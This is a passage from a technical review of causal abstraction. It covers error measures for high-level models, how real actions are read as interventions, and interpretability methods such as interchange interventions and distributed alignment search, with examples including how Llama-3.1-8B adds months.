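| Ignores a backup path to the output | detected | missed | missed |
| Wrong intermediate value, corrected later | detected | detected | missed |
| Adds a mediator that has no effect | detected | detected | detected |
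| Wrong rule for a state that no input produces | detected | detected | detected |
| Leaves out the effect of a real mediator | detected | detected | missed |

About 30 random interventions were enough to detect most incorrect models, although the gas needed more. The number needed depends mainly on how rare the error is. In the ranking program, the incorrect model misplaces the first item only when that item is the smallest, which happens in one out of ℓ lists of ℓ items, so the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to ℓ. As a rule of thumb, about 3/p random tests give a 95% chance of finding an error that affects a share p of cases, so an error in one case per thousand takes about 3,000 tests.

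The gas simulation shows what the numbers look like for a familiar theory. It has 128 particles, and these are the average errors at low density:

| Predicted quantity | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure, from volume and temperature | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Volume, from pressure and temperature | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| Temperature, from pressure and volume | 0.028 | 0.044 |

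Méloux and colleagues describe the van der Waals equation as slightly more accurate in most conditions, but in this table it is better only for pressure, and each figure is based on ten samples. Its advantage is clearer as density rises, because its error stays below 0.05 up to a higher density than the other equation's. Above a density of 0.45, in the simulation's units, both equations fail, with errors near 1. The measure also identifies the correct form of the law. When pressure is set proportional to a power of temperature, the error is close to 0 for a power of 1 and rises to about 0.7 for a power of 0.5.

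The evidence for the faithfulness test is narrower than the headline result suggests. In at least eight of the ten systems, the high-level model leaves out no variable that the test could disturb, so the two versions of CAE are identical. The evidence comes mostly from the systems in the first two rows of the error table, which Méloux and colleagues designed to contain a hidden influence. In several systems, including the gas, the simulation also outputs the high-level quantities directly, and the state map leaves them unchanged. Those systems test whether two models predict the same totals, but do little to test the choice of state map.

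Méloux and colleagues prove that CAE, too, adds up along a chain if it uses total variation, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. Because CAE is an average, the proof also requires that the random interventions used to test the second link be the ones that the first link produces, with the same frequencies. Two teams that validate neighbouring links with different sets of interventions therefore cannot simply add their errors.

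### Learning the maps when both levels are known

An error measure can also serve as a training objective. The easiest case is when data exist for both levels and only the maps between them are missing. If both models are linear, the state map is a matrix, and regression on simultaneous recordings of both levels can estimate it.

Massidda studies how to learn an abstraction from data for linear models. Saulus and colleagues note that the method, like several related ones, needs data or distributions from both levels. It covers only hard interventions, so the learned map is not guaranteed to hold under interventions that change mechanisms.

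### Shift interventions and a chosen target

A shift intervention adds a constant to the output of a variable's mechanism, so it is an interventional, like the extra $10,000 of income. Shifts suit linear models because the change they make to each downstream variable is the same in every context, so a linear summary also changes by a fixed amount.

In the earlier example with the effects Z₁ = W₁ + 3W₂ and Z₂ = 2W₁, fixing W₁ alone has no counterpart among hard interventions on the average cause. Adding 2 to W₁ corresponds to adding 1 to the average cause, and it raises the average effect by 3, whatever W₂ is. So an intervention that shifts only part of a group can have a high-level counterpart, even though fixing the value of that part usually has none.

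*Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, by Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, uses shifts to learn a small model around one outcome. According to Saulus and colleagues, the method needs interventional data from the low-level model and a target variable that the user chooses in advance. It learns the reduced model together with a map from low-level shifts to high-level interventions. According to Méloux and colleagues, the method measures error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over interventions.

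The best summary depends on the target outcome, so a reduction learned for one outcome may be wrong for another. In the example above, the right single cause is W₁ + 3W₂ if the outcome is Z₁, and W₁ alone if the outcome is Z₂. If the outcome is the average of Z₁ and Z₂, the average of W₁ and W₂ works.

### Discovering the high-level variables

The hardest case is a system for which nobody has proposed high-level variables. Saulus and colleagues start from low-level data alone and assume that the low-level variables influence each other only through a few hidden factors. If 20 genes all affect the same 30 others through one factor, the graph has 600 arrows, but it can be fully described with 20 arrows into the factor and 30 out of it. Such a graph is called low-rank. The factors become the variables of the high-level model, and the state map computes each factor from the low-level variables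 that feed into it.

Suppose the high-level factors are A = X₁ + X₂ and B = X₃ + X₄, with X₃ = A, X₄ = 2A and X₅ = B. Then B = 3A. Fixing X₃ to 5 changes this mechanism to B = 2A + 5, but if X₄ has already been fixed to 1, the same operation gives B = 6. A hard intervention on one low-level variable thus corresponds to a high-level intervention whose result depends on the mechanism already in place. Saulus and colleagues prove that every low-level hard intervention has such a counterpart. They avoid the restriction to whole groups by allowing more kinds of intervention at the high level.

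Data can identify the factors only under further conditions. The most important is that each factor has two anchors, one low-level variable that feeds into no other factor and one that depends on no other factor. In the example, X₁ and X₃ are anchors for A. The user must know the number of factors but not which variables are anchors. Even then, the data determine a factor's values only up to a change of scale in the linear case, and up to any one-to-one relabelling in general.

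Saulus and colleagues tested the method on artificial systems with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors, using a mixture of ordinary and interventional data. They used five graphs per setting, trained 60 models for each graph, and kept the one that fitted held-out data best. Where theory allows recovery up to scale, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. The true factors scored 0.64 to 0.70 after a random rotation had mixed them together, so 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds. In the least successful setting, the learned factors scored 0.73 and the mixed ones 0.68.

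They also applied the method to five small neural networks that decide whether a number up to one million is divisible by 6. The method learned three factors from the activations of 96 neurons. These factors matched relevant concepts, such as divisibility by 2 or 3, with an average score of 0.72 on a measure of dependence that allows for nonlinear relations. Irrelevant concepts, such as divisibility by 7, scored 0.07. Divisibility by 2 was the clearest, with a correlation of 0.80, while divisibility by 3 scored only 0.32 on the nonlinear measure. A network may use some other strategy that works for numbers up to a million. The scores show that the factors contain the right information, but Saulus and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether changing a factor would change the network's answer as the high-level model predicts.

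### Which applications change mechanisms

The theory of soft interventions is well ahead of its scientific use. Most applications still set variables to values:

| Application | Intervention on the detailed model | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The ten simulated systems | set inputs or internal variables | hard |
| El Niño | set every wind speed on a grid | hard, and only hypothetical |
| Brain activity and behaviour | set the complete neural state | hard |
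| Learned maps between linear models | set variables | hard |
| Epidemic surrogates | set the transmission rate to 0 for a period | hard or soft, depending on the variables |
| Targeted reduction | add a constant | interventional |
| Low-rank discovery | set low-level variables | hard below, interventional above |

In the climate case, Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can set the winds over the Pacific, but they regard the intervention as well defined. The learned high-level model predicted the effects of wind patterns only approximately.

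Brain research has a similar gap between definition and practice. Méloux and colleagues describe a framework by Grosse-Wentrup and co-authors in which two neural states may share a cognitive label only if setting the brain to either one gives the same distribution of behaviour. A stricter version also requires the two states to lead to the same label at the next moment. Both criteria involve setting a whole neural state, which is far beyond present experiments on people. The measured variables can also be unsuitable. Each scalp electrode records a mixture of signals from different parts of the cortex, so Rischel and Weichwald suggest first transforming the recordings into variables that correspond to cortical activity.

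Epidemic surrogates come closest to a practical use of soft interventions. Dyer and colleagues need simulator runs under the policies of interest, which are easier to produce than real experiments. A lockdown is a hard intervention if the transmission rate is a variable in the model, because it fixes that rate to 0. If the model contains only people's states, the same lockdown is a soft intervention, because it replaces the rule by which susceptible people become infected, while infected people go on recovering as before.

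In the validation study, Méloux and colleagues create an incorrect abstraction of the processor by holding the top bit of the accumulator, a register with values from 0 to 255, at 0. They count this as a broken system that a good measure should reject. With interventionals, they could instead have kept the abstraction and described the fault at the high level as "subtract 128 from any value of 128 or more", just as a soft intervention describes the faulty adder.

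A low error under hard interventions does not guarantee a low error when mechanisms change, so those changes need to be tested separately. In the adder with an alarm, counting the 1s in the output gives an error of 0 under every hard intervention on whole groups. After the rewiring, though, the best rule based on that count is wrong for one input in four.

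## Deciding which real-world action counts as which intervention

In a simulation, the experimenter knows which intervention took place because they specified it. Outside a simulation, the experimenter performs an action, such as giving patients a drug, and has to decide which intervention in the model it corresponds to. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald call a rule for deciding this an interpretation in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, and they argue that a causal model makes no testable predictions about actions without one.

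The models are causal Bayesian networks, in which each variable's mechanism is the variable's probability distribution given its parents. A model is interventionally valid, for a given rule and set of interventions, if it predicts correctly whenever the rule counts an action as one of those interventions. If a prediction fails, either the model or the rule may be wrong.

### A rule that no experiment can contradict

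Suppose two quantities, A and B, are correlated. Sofia, a character in Jørgensen and colleagues' opening dialogue, holds that A causes B. Her model predicts that setting B to 5 leaves A's distribution unchanged, with mean 0 and variance 1. But some action makes B equal 5 and A equal 1 every time.

Sofia can defend her model against this apparent refutation by arguing that the action set both A and B, since an intervention on B alone would not have changed A. Her model correctly predicts the result of setting A to 1 and B to 5.

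Her defence follows the usual definition of an intervention. As a rule, it counts an action as an intervention if three conditions hold:

- The variables named in the intervention get the mechanisms it specifies.
- All other variables keep the mechanisms they have in the model.
- The action creates no dependence that the model's graph rules out.

Under these conditions, an action counts as a given intervention exactly when its results match the model's prediction for it. Every model that fits the data without interventions is therefore valid, and no experiment can refute it. Someone who believes that B causes A can use the same rule, and no experiment can refute that belief either.

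In another of their examples, Z₁ and Z₂ are each 1 half the time and agree 60% of the time. Four actions are available:

| Result of the action | If Z₁ causes Z₂ | If Z₂ causes Z₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Z₂ is always 1, and Z₁ is 1 in 60% of cases | changes both mechanisms | sets Z₂ to 1 |
| Z₂ is always 0, and Z₁ is 1 in 40% of cases | changes both mechanisms | sets Z₂ to 0 |
| Z₁ is always 1, and Z₂ is 1 in 50% of cases | changes both mechanisms | sets Z₁ to 1 |
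| Z₁ is always 0, and Z₂ is 1 in 50% of cases | changes both mechanisms | sets Z₁ to 0 |

Both models are valid under the circular rule. The second describes the actions more simply, but preferring it for that reason requires a different rule.

### Why reasonable demands lead back to circularity

Any sensible rule requires an action to do to the named variables what the intervention says. An action that leaves B at 7 is not "set B to 5". Jørgensen and colleagues consider four further demands:

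1. **Matching effects.** If an action has exactly the effects that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. **One reading.** An action cannot count as two interventions with different predictions.
3. **Independence from the list.** Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeller has listed.
4. **No new dependence.** An action that creates a dependence ruled out by the graph does not count as any intervention.

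Together, the four demands imply the circular rule for every action that changes the distribution of the variables, although each demand sounds harmless on its own. Suppose a rule meets all four and counts an action as intervention d. By the fourth demand, the action's result fits the graph, so some intervention b in the model produces exactly that result, if necessary by replacing every mechanism. If b is added to the list, the action counts as b by the first demand and still counts as d by the third. By the second, b and d must have the same prediction. Since b's prediction is correct, d's is too.

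The proof depends on a wide choice of interventions. If only hard interventions were available, often no b would match the result. Soft interventions make it possible to abstract more systems, but Jørgensen and colleagues warn that they also make it easier to explain away a failed prediction.

### What the non-circular rules give up

| Rule | Demand it gives up | What can refute a model |
|---|---|---|
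| Count only perfect interventions | matching effects | an action that cuts some variables off from their causes and changes how others depend on theirs |
| Ignore what happens to the other variables | one reading | an action that changes several mechanisms |
| Count only the simplest suitable action | matching effects and one reading | a wrong prediction for the simplest action |
| Choose between readings by a fixed order | independence from the list | an action whose preferred reading predicts wrongly |
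| Allow new dependences | no new dependence | an action that creates a dependence ruled out by the graph |

The last two rules are less useful. Jørgensen and colleagues include the fixed order mainly to show that the third demand does not follow from the others, and the rule that allows new dependences can never refute a model whose graph connects every pair of variables.

Perfect interventions here are what Eberhardt and Scheines call structural interventions. They cut a variable off from its parents but need not fix it to a single value. Under the first rule, any other variable that has parents must still depend on them, but the way it depends on them may change.

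This rule is enough to refute a model in which heart disease depends on total cholesterol. Suppose LDL and HDL vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, and heart disease has a score of 2 × LDL − HDL plus noise. In observational data, the average score rises by 0.5 for each unit of total cholesterol. An action that raises average LDL by 1 also raises the average total by 1, so the rule counts it as an intervention on the total. The model predicts that the score will rise by 0.5, but it rises by 2. An experimenter can discover this without knowing that LDL and HDL exist. Under the circular rule, the same action would count as an intervention on both the total and heart disease, so the result would not refute the model.

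The rule never counts an action as a soft intervention that leaves a variable dependent on its parents, so a model used with this rule makes no prediction about what happens when a doctor adopts a new formula for a dose.

**Ignoring the other variables.** The second rule counts an action as an intervention if it gives the named variables the specified mechanisms, their old mechanisms no longer fit, and the result respects the graph. The action that makes A equal 1 and B equal 5 now counts as "set A to 1", "set B to 5" and "set both". It refutes Sofia's model and would also refute a model in which B causes A.

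Under this rule, no model of total cholesterol and heart disease is valid in either causal direction if it must cover interventions on both. If heart disease caused total cholesterol, raising the average heart disease score by 1 should raise average total cholesterol by 1/6. But raising average LDL by 0.5, which raises the average score by 1, raises average total cholesterol by 0.5.

The rule also means that a model correctly identified from some actions may not be valid for others. In another example, one action raises A's mean by 1 and B's mean by 0.5, and a second changes only B. These experiments can identify the graph as A → B. A third, untried action raises both means by 1. Under the rule, this counts as an intervention on A, so the learned model wrongly predicts that B's mean will rise by 0.5.

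Jørgensen and colleagues compare this rule to reading "if" as "in every case where". Ordinary conditionals are less strict. In David Lewis's example, a party would have been lively if Otto had come, but dreary if both Otto and Anna had come. The first conditional can be true even though Otto's presence does not guarantee a lively party.

The third rule avoids this by counting only the simplest of the actions that the second rule would accept. Suppose people in a study smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week and also begin hard exercise. They have taken up smoking, but we learn little from them about the effect of smoking alone. The third rule excludes their action because they could have smoked without changing their exercise.

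One then needs a measure of simplicity from outside the model. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with six positions, three on the left with rewards +1, −1 and +1, and three on the right with rewards −1, +1 and −1. The model says that going left gives +1 with probability 2/3. Here are two ways to define the simplest way of going left:

| Measure of simplicity | Simplest way to go left | Probability of +1 | Is the model valid? |
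|---|---|---|---|
| Least specific choice of position | choose among the three at random | 2/3 | yes |
| Fewest steps | always take the middle position | 0 | no |

The choice of measure settles which micro-realisation represents "go left", so it also settles whether the model is valid.

### Starting from the actions

Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, avoid the circularity by starting with a set of elementary actions rather than a causal graph. They then define a graph as valid if each elementary action changes the mechanism of only one variable.

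In one of their examples, a child releases a ball on a sloping track, and the ball's starting height determines its speed at a sensor. An older child may choose higher starting points without changing how speed depends on height, while moving the sensor changes that dependence but not the heights. Changing the distribution of speeds while keeping the distribution of heights for each speed would require coordinating both changes. Height is therefore the cause if the simple actions count as the interventions.

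When the high-level variables are averages, the causal direction between them can depend on which low-level variables someone can change. Suppose X₁ causes Y₁ and Y₂ causes X₂, where each effect copies its cause, and the high-level variables are the average of the Xs and the average of the Ys. Someone who can change only X₁ and Y₁ will find that the X average causes the Y average, while someone who can change only X₂ and Y₂ will find that the Y average causes the X average. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that in such cases causal direction is not a property of the system alone.

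Jørgensen and colleagues think the definition may be too strict, because it requires an action for every variable. A model of a treatment, an outcome and a common cause can be useful even if people can change only how patients receive the treatment. The definition also requires comparing mechanisms before and after an action, which is sometimes impossible. If X was always 0 before the action and is always 1 after it, we cannot tell from the data whether Y's dependence on X has changed.

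### The adder with an extra bit

Jørgensen and colleagues modify the binary adder from Massidda and colleagues to give a case in which a soft abstraction turns a valid model into an invalid one. They add a bit X₀ that affects nothing else, and a matching high-level bit Y₀. The bits X₀, X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coin flips. The only available action sets X₀ to 0 and the sum bit X₄ to 1.

The circuit is valid under the perfect-intervention rule. In the high-level model, Y₀ is now always 0, Y₁ and Y₂ have their usual distributions, and Y₃ still depends on them. Under the rule, the action therefore counts as "set Y₀ to 0". The model then predicts that Y₃ keeps its usual mean of 1, but the actual mean is 3/2, so the high-level model is invalid.

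A defender of soft abstraction can reply that it supplies its own translation. The explicit intervention map sends the action to "set Y₀ to 0 and change Y₃'s mechanism to 2Y₁Y₂ + 1". Since Y₁Y₂ is 1 a quarter of the time, the predicted mean is 2 × ¼ + 1 = 3/2. The whole distribution matches too:

| | Y₃ = 0 | Y₃ = 1 | Y₃ = 2 | Y₃ = 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for "set Y₀ to 0" | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
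| Prediction for the translated intervention | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/2 |
| Circuit after the action | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/2 |

Neither paper includes this calculation for the extended adder, but it is easy to check by hand. The perfect-intervention rule cannot select the translated intervention, because Y₃'s new mechanism depends on Y₁ and Y₂. It selects "set Y₀ to 0" instead because it tests only whether Y₃ still depends on its parents, not whether that dependence has changed.

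The reply works for any soft abstraction if the high-level contexts have the distribution that τ produces from the low-level ones. We can then count an action as ω(i) whenever it counts as i at the low level. If the low-level model is valid, it correctly predicts the result of i. By consistency, applying τ to that prediction gives the high-level prediction for ω(i), so the high-level prediction is also correct.

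The intervention map classifies an action by what happened to the circuit, so one can apply it before looking at Y₃. Someone who sees only the high-level variables could notice that Y₃ is never 0 or 2 and conclude that its mechanism has changed. But they would then be repeating Sofia's defence, because they would be reclassifying the action after the prediction failed.

The objection shows that a high-level model is incomplete without its intervention map. Someone who has only the model and applies a general rule to the high-level data may make wrong predictions. But the objection does not show that soft abstraction gives wrong predictions when the low-level intervention is known.

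### Two examples with τ-abstraction

Jørgensen and colleagues make the same objection to τ-abstraction. The low-level model has one variable, X, which takes the values 1 to 4 with equal probability. The high-level model encodes these values as two independent fair bits, so 1 becomes (0, 0) and 2 becomes (0, 1). The allowed interventions set X to a number. Setting X to 1 makes both bits 0, but under the rule that ignores other variables, this also counts as "set the second bit to 0". Setting only the second bit should leave the first bit random, so the high-level model fails.

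The same reply applies. ω correctly translates "set X to 1" as "set both bits to 0". It never produces an intervention on one bit alone, so the model fails only on an intervention that the abstraction does not cover.

In their second example, X₁ and X₂ are independent, X₃ is their sum plus noise, and actions can fix X₁, X₂ or both. The low-level model is invalid under the rule that ignores other variables, because fixing both X₁ and X₂ also counts as fixing X₁ alone, which should leave X₂ random. The high-level model keeps only X₃ and the total X₁ + X₂. It is valid for every set of interventions, because every action changes the distribution of the total but not its effect on X₃.

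Yet the high-level model is not a τ-abstraction. If we fix X₁ alone, the total can still take any value, so ω maps the action to "do nothing", even though the action changes the distribution of the total. Requiring a τ-abstraction would exclude a model that predicts correctly. The example also shows that summarising can turn an invalid model into a valid one, which is a reason to prefer a high-level model even when a detailed one is available.

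### Where the regress stops

Jørgensen and colleagues recognise that work on causal abstraction implicitly uses the low-level model to interpret actions at the high level. They object that one still has to decide which low-level intervention an action performs. If that requires a more detailed model, the same question arises for that model, and the regress may never end. For example, replacing total cholesterol with LDL and HDL helps only if it is clear what counts as an intervention on LDL. It may not be, because a drug that lowers LDL may have other effects.

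They accept that the regress stops in artificial neural networks. A network's program specifies how each unit's activation depends on others, so there is no doubt about what setting an activation means. The circular rule is harmless at this level because the program gives an independent reason to accept one causal model over its rivals.

Developers who want a language model to be more honest could train it on human feedback or use constitutional AI, which trains a model with a written set of principles. There is no shared convention for whether these methods count as the same intervention on honesty, so a causal theory of the model's behaviour would have to specify which of the model's attributes besides honesty each method may change.

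## Testing a high-level explanation of a neural network

An artificial neural network can serve directly as the low-level model because setting one of its units is a well-defined intervention. The high-level model is an algorithm that researchers think the network uses. They test it by making matching interventions on both models and checking whether the algorithm still predicts the network's output.

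### Interchange interventions

The test has six steps:

1. Write the proposed algorithm as a causal model, with a variable for each intermediate result.
2. Align its inputs and outputs with the network's, and align each intermediate variable with a group of units.
3. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. Run the network on the source and record the activations of one group.
4. Run the network on the base with that group fixed to the recorded activations.
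5. Run the algorithm on the base with the aligned variable fixed to its value on the source.
6. Compare the two outputs, then repeat with other pairs of inputs.

An interchange intervention fixes part of a model to the value it takes on a different input. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) also uses these interventions in training, to give a network the internal structure of a chosen algorithm.

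The test uses activations recorded on a real input because an activation pattern has no label of its own. Geiger and colleagues label each pattern by the input that produced it, called the source. If the algorithm's variable is True on the source, the pattern counts as True. A pattern that no input produces has no high-level value, so the test never uses it. If two inputs produce the same pattern but give the variable different values, the alignment fails.

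Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree:

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often a network L and a high-level model H give the same output under matching interventions. For each pair of inputs (b, s), both models run on b, but a group of neurons in L is set to the values it takes on s, and the corresponding variable in H is set to the value it takes on s. IIA is the share of pairs for which the two outputs are equal.

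Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a special case of the general error measure. Each swap scores 1 if the network's output matches the algorithm's and 0 otherwise, and IIA is the average score. If every base input serves as its own source, the swaps change nothing, and IIA only measures how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

### Two pairs of shapes

The hierarchical equality task is the earlier task of comparing two pairs of bits, but with triangles, squares and pentagons instead of bits. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. As before, the obvious algorithm computes whether each pair matches, giving Y₁ and Y₂, and then checks whether Y₁ equals Y₂.

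Geiger and colleagues illustrate a swap of Y₂ with these inputs:

| | First pair | Second pair | Y₁ | Y₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | pentagon, pentagon | triangle, square | True | False | False |
| Source | square, pentagon | triangle, triangle | False | True | False |
| Base with Y₂ from the source | as in the base | as in the base | True | True | True |

The answer is False for both inputs but True after the swap, so a network cannot pass by repeating its answer to either input.

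Geiger and colleagues also built a small network for the task by choosing its weights by hand. It represents each shape by two numbers. In the first hidden layer, four units hold the differences within the first pair and four hold those within the second. Adding up each group gives two distances, p and q, which are 0 when the pair matches. The later layers compute

score = |p − q| − (1 − ε)(p + q),

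where ε is a small positive number. The score is positive exactly when one pair matches and the other does not, so a positive score should mean False. (The network as printed treats it as True, which reverses every answer.)

With ε = 0.1, the base has p = 0, q = 1.617 and a score of 0.162. The source has p = 1.581, q = 0 and a score of 0.158. The answer to both is False. Copying the second pair's four units from the source into the base changes q to 0, so the score becomes 0 and the answer becomes True, as the algorithm predicts.

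The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 pairs of a base and a source. Swapping both variables at once requires two sources, which gives 531,441 combinations. Geiger and colleagues provide code that confirms agreement on all of them, so IIA is 100%.

A lower score should be compared with a baseline. Suppose a network computes the answer directly from the shapes, and the units aligned with Y₂ have no effect on the output. Two random inputs have the same value of Y₂ in five cases out of nine, and in those cases the algorithm also predicts that the output won't change. This network would have an IIA of 56% even though nothing in it plays the role of Y₂.

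### Learning which axes to swap

Unlike the hand-built network, a trained network may not keep each variable in its own units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for such cases. A layer's activations are a point in a space with one axis per unit. DAS learns a rotation of these axes, then swaps the coordinates along a few of the rotated axes, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also describes.

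If h_b and h_s are the layer's activations on the base and the source, the swap produces

h′ = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b),

where the columns of R are the chosen axes. Rᵀ reads the coordinates along these axes, and R converts the difference back into activations. Everything perpendicular to the axes keeps its value from the base.

In the earlier example of a rotation by 20 degrees, where the output is X₁ AND X₂, the base (0, 1) has activations (0.342, 0.940) and the source (1, 0) has activations (0.940, −0.342). The coordinate along the axis for X₁ is 0 for the base and 1 for the source. Replacing the base's coordinate with the source's gives activations (1.282, 0.598), which encode (1, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1, as it should.

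Swapping the first unit instead gives (0.940, 0.940), and the output stays 0. Over all 16 pairs of inputs, swapping along the correct axis always matches the algorithm. Swapping the first unit matches it 13 times, an IIA of 81%, which is only one more match than a swap that changed nothing would produce.

In practice, the researcher doesn't know the axes in advance. They choose a layer and the number of axes, k, and keep the network's weights fixed. DAS starts with arbitrary axes, performs swaps on many pairs of inputs and compares the outputs with the algorithm's. It then adjusts the axes by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch. The reported IIA should come from pairs not used in this training.

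*Finding Alignments* applied the method to a three-layer network trained on the equality task, with random vectors in place of shapes. The algorithm is not apparent from the weights of such a network, but Geiger and colleagues report that DAS can find a rotation under which the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. Stanford NLP's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* provides a notebook for running the analysis on this task.

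The search can also fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for a variable that records whether a carry enters a column in problems with four-digit numbers. It used a version of DAS that also learns how many axes to swap. On held-out problems, IIA was 1.6% for one version of the model and 12.5% for another. Every swap in this test should have changed exactly one digit of the answer, so a swap with no effect would score 0. That makes these figures not comparable with IIA on random pairs, where a swap with no effect often counts as correct.

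### How Llama adds months

At least two algorithms can answer the question "What month is six months after August?" One moves six steps around a circle of twelve months. The other treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Both always give the same answer, so only their intermediate values can distinguish them. Earlier work found that language models represent months in a circle, which makes the first algorithm a natural guess.

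Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested the two on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta. They asked similar questions about weekdays and hours, and included ordinary sums of numbers from 1 to 100. When the number of steps was at most one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours.

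A language model divides text into tokens, which are roughly word-sized, and computes a vector of activations for each token at each layer. Feucht and colleagues used DAS to look for three variables in the last token's vector: the starting month, the number of steps and the resulting month. They searched each layer, using up to 8 axes for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and sums.

The computation appears to happen in layer 18. Just before that layer's neurons act, IIA is above 95% for both the starting month and the number of steps. Just afterwards, IIA for the starting month falls by about 80 points, while IIA for the resulting month reaches 100%. The pattern is similar for all four kinds of question.

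This locates the computation but does not identify the algorithm. For that, Feucht and colleagues swapped activations between months and ordinary sums:

| Source | Base | Prediction of the addition algorithm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 8 = | a question about months | February | about as accurate as the model's normal answers about months |
| Six months after August | a sum | 14 | the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of swaps |

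The swaps from months into sums are more informative. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, so the circular algorithm would give them the same intermediate value. But after the swap, the model outputs 9 for one and 21 for the other, and never a month. When the model had answered the original question about months incorrectly, the swap still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

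Feucht and colleagues then found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of layer 18, that do much of the adding. Setting them to 0 reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to 0 reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that respond to the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal arithmetic but not a cycle of 12.

The explanation is incomplete. More than a third of the swaps from months into sums may not have given the predicted number, and Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model converts 14 to February. The evidence still clearly favours addition, because nothing in the circular algorithm would produce numbers above 12.

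### When an algorithm fits only some inputs

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 70% is hard to interpret. The algorithm could be correct for most inputs and wrong for the rest, or it could be a misleading description that happens to give many correct answers. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) addresses this by allowing different algorithms for different inputs.

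GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, was trained to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. An algorithm for this task could add X and Y first, add another pair first, or add all three at once. DAS showed the three numbers stored separately up to layer 4 and a completed sum at layer 11. Between those layers, no informative algorithm fitted perfectly, although adding X and Y first fitted better than adding another pair first. This may be because the model reads from left to right and has not yet seen Z when it processes Y.

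An algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the final sum always has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, but it doesn't explain how the network computes that sum. Pîslar and colleagues call this algorithm trivial. They assign each input either to it or to an informative algorithm, and define the strength of an explanation as the share of inputs assigned to an informative algorithm. Requiring a higher IIA usually lowers the strength.

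To choose the groups, they first perform every swap between every pair of inputs. For a required accuracy, a search then finds the largest set of inputs it can for one algorithm, removes those inputs, and repeats with the rest. The search adds inputs greedily, so a better division may exist.

The clearest results come from a second task, which evaluates logical formulas such as NOT (NOT X AND Y). It has 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, with a required IIA of 100%, no single algorithm covered more than half the inputs. One combination of algorithms covered 75%, and another covered 88%. The second combination represents the hypothesis that the layer stores whether the formula negates X for some inputs, and stores X after both the inner and outer operators have acted on it for other inputs. At a required IIA of 80%, each algorithm on its own covered all the inputs, so combining them did not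 increase coverage.

The search groups inputs by which swaps succeed, so part of the improvement comes from selection. The groups would be more convincing if a simple rule described them and held on inputs the search had not used.

### Testing a variable without a complete algorithm

For many tasks, nobody can write down an algorithm. Answering a science question, for instance, requires knowledge that no short program contains. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, observe that IIA depends only on the answer the algorithm gives after a swap. A researcher can therefore specify these answers directly, without writing an algorithm.

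Their specification consists of a list of possible answers, one for each value of the variable, and a rule for which answer a swap should produce. In one example, the variable is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The base question asks what colour coconuts are. Its options are labelled X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. In the source question, the fourth option is correct. If the swap transfers the position, the answer to the coconut question should change from C to A.

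The method doesn't require correct answers either. Muratore and Mathis measure how the model divides its probability among the options of the source question, and train the axes so that the model divides it the same way on the base question after the swap. The training therefore targets the model's own answer, even when that answer is wrong.

They tested this with science questions and Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google that answered 79.7% of the training questions correctly. The most telling cases are the 111 held-out pairs in which the model gets the source question wrong. The table gives the share of these in which the swap transferred the model's own answer:

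| What the axes learned to reproduce | Model's answer transferred |
|---|---|
| The model's full division of probability | 85.9% |
| The model's preferred answer | 79.3% |
| The correct answer | 72.1% |

On a public benchmark of tasks with known algorithms, the method matched DAS when both had the same data and amount of training. It did worse than DAS on questions about attributes of entities, where the model's probabilities were more spread out.

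Muratore and Mathis also trained a controller that steers the network toward a requested answer without using a source question. The controller changes activations only along the learned axes and produced the requested option in 94.8% of held-out multiple-choice cases. For the carry in addition, it succeeded in 63.7% of cases, compared with 50.8% for swaps and 50% for chance.

The list of answers can be hard to write. For the carry, it contains the sum with the carry and the sum without it, so writing it requires solving the problem. The method also explains less than a complete algorithm would, because it tests how one variable affects the answer but not how the network computes that variable. The network may also have other ways to reach the answer. Using axes trained on letter labels to transfer a position into a question with digit labels changed the answer to match in fewer than half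 the cases, although the model answered 95% of such questions correctly.

### What kind of intervention each operation is

Researchers also change networks in ways that do not involve a source input. The table classifies the common operations by whether the new mechanism is constant, still responds to its inputs, or refers to the old mechanism:

| Operation | What it does | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
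| Activation patching, whole vector | Replaces activations with those from another input | Hard | The new value does not depend on the base |
| Activation patching, learned axes | Replaces some rotated coordinates | Interventional | The other coordinates keep what the old mechanism gives |
| Ablation with 0 or an average | Sets activations to a constant | Hard | The new mechanism is constant |
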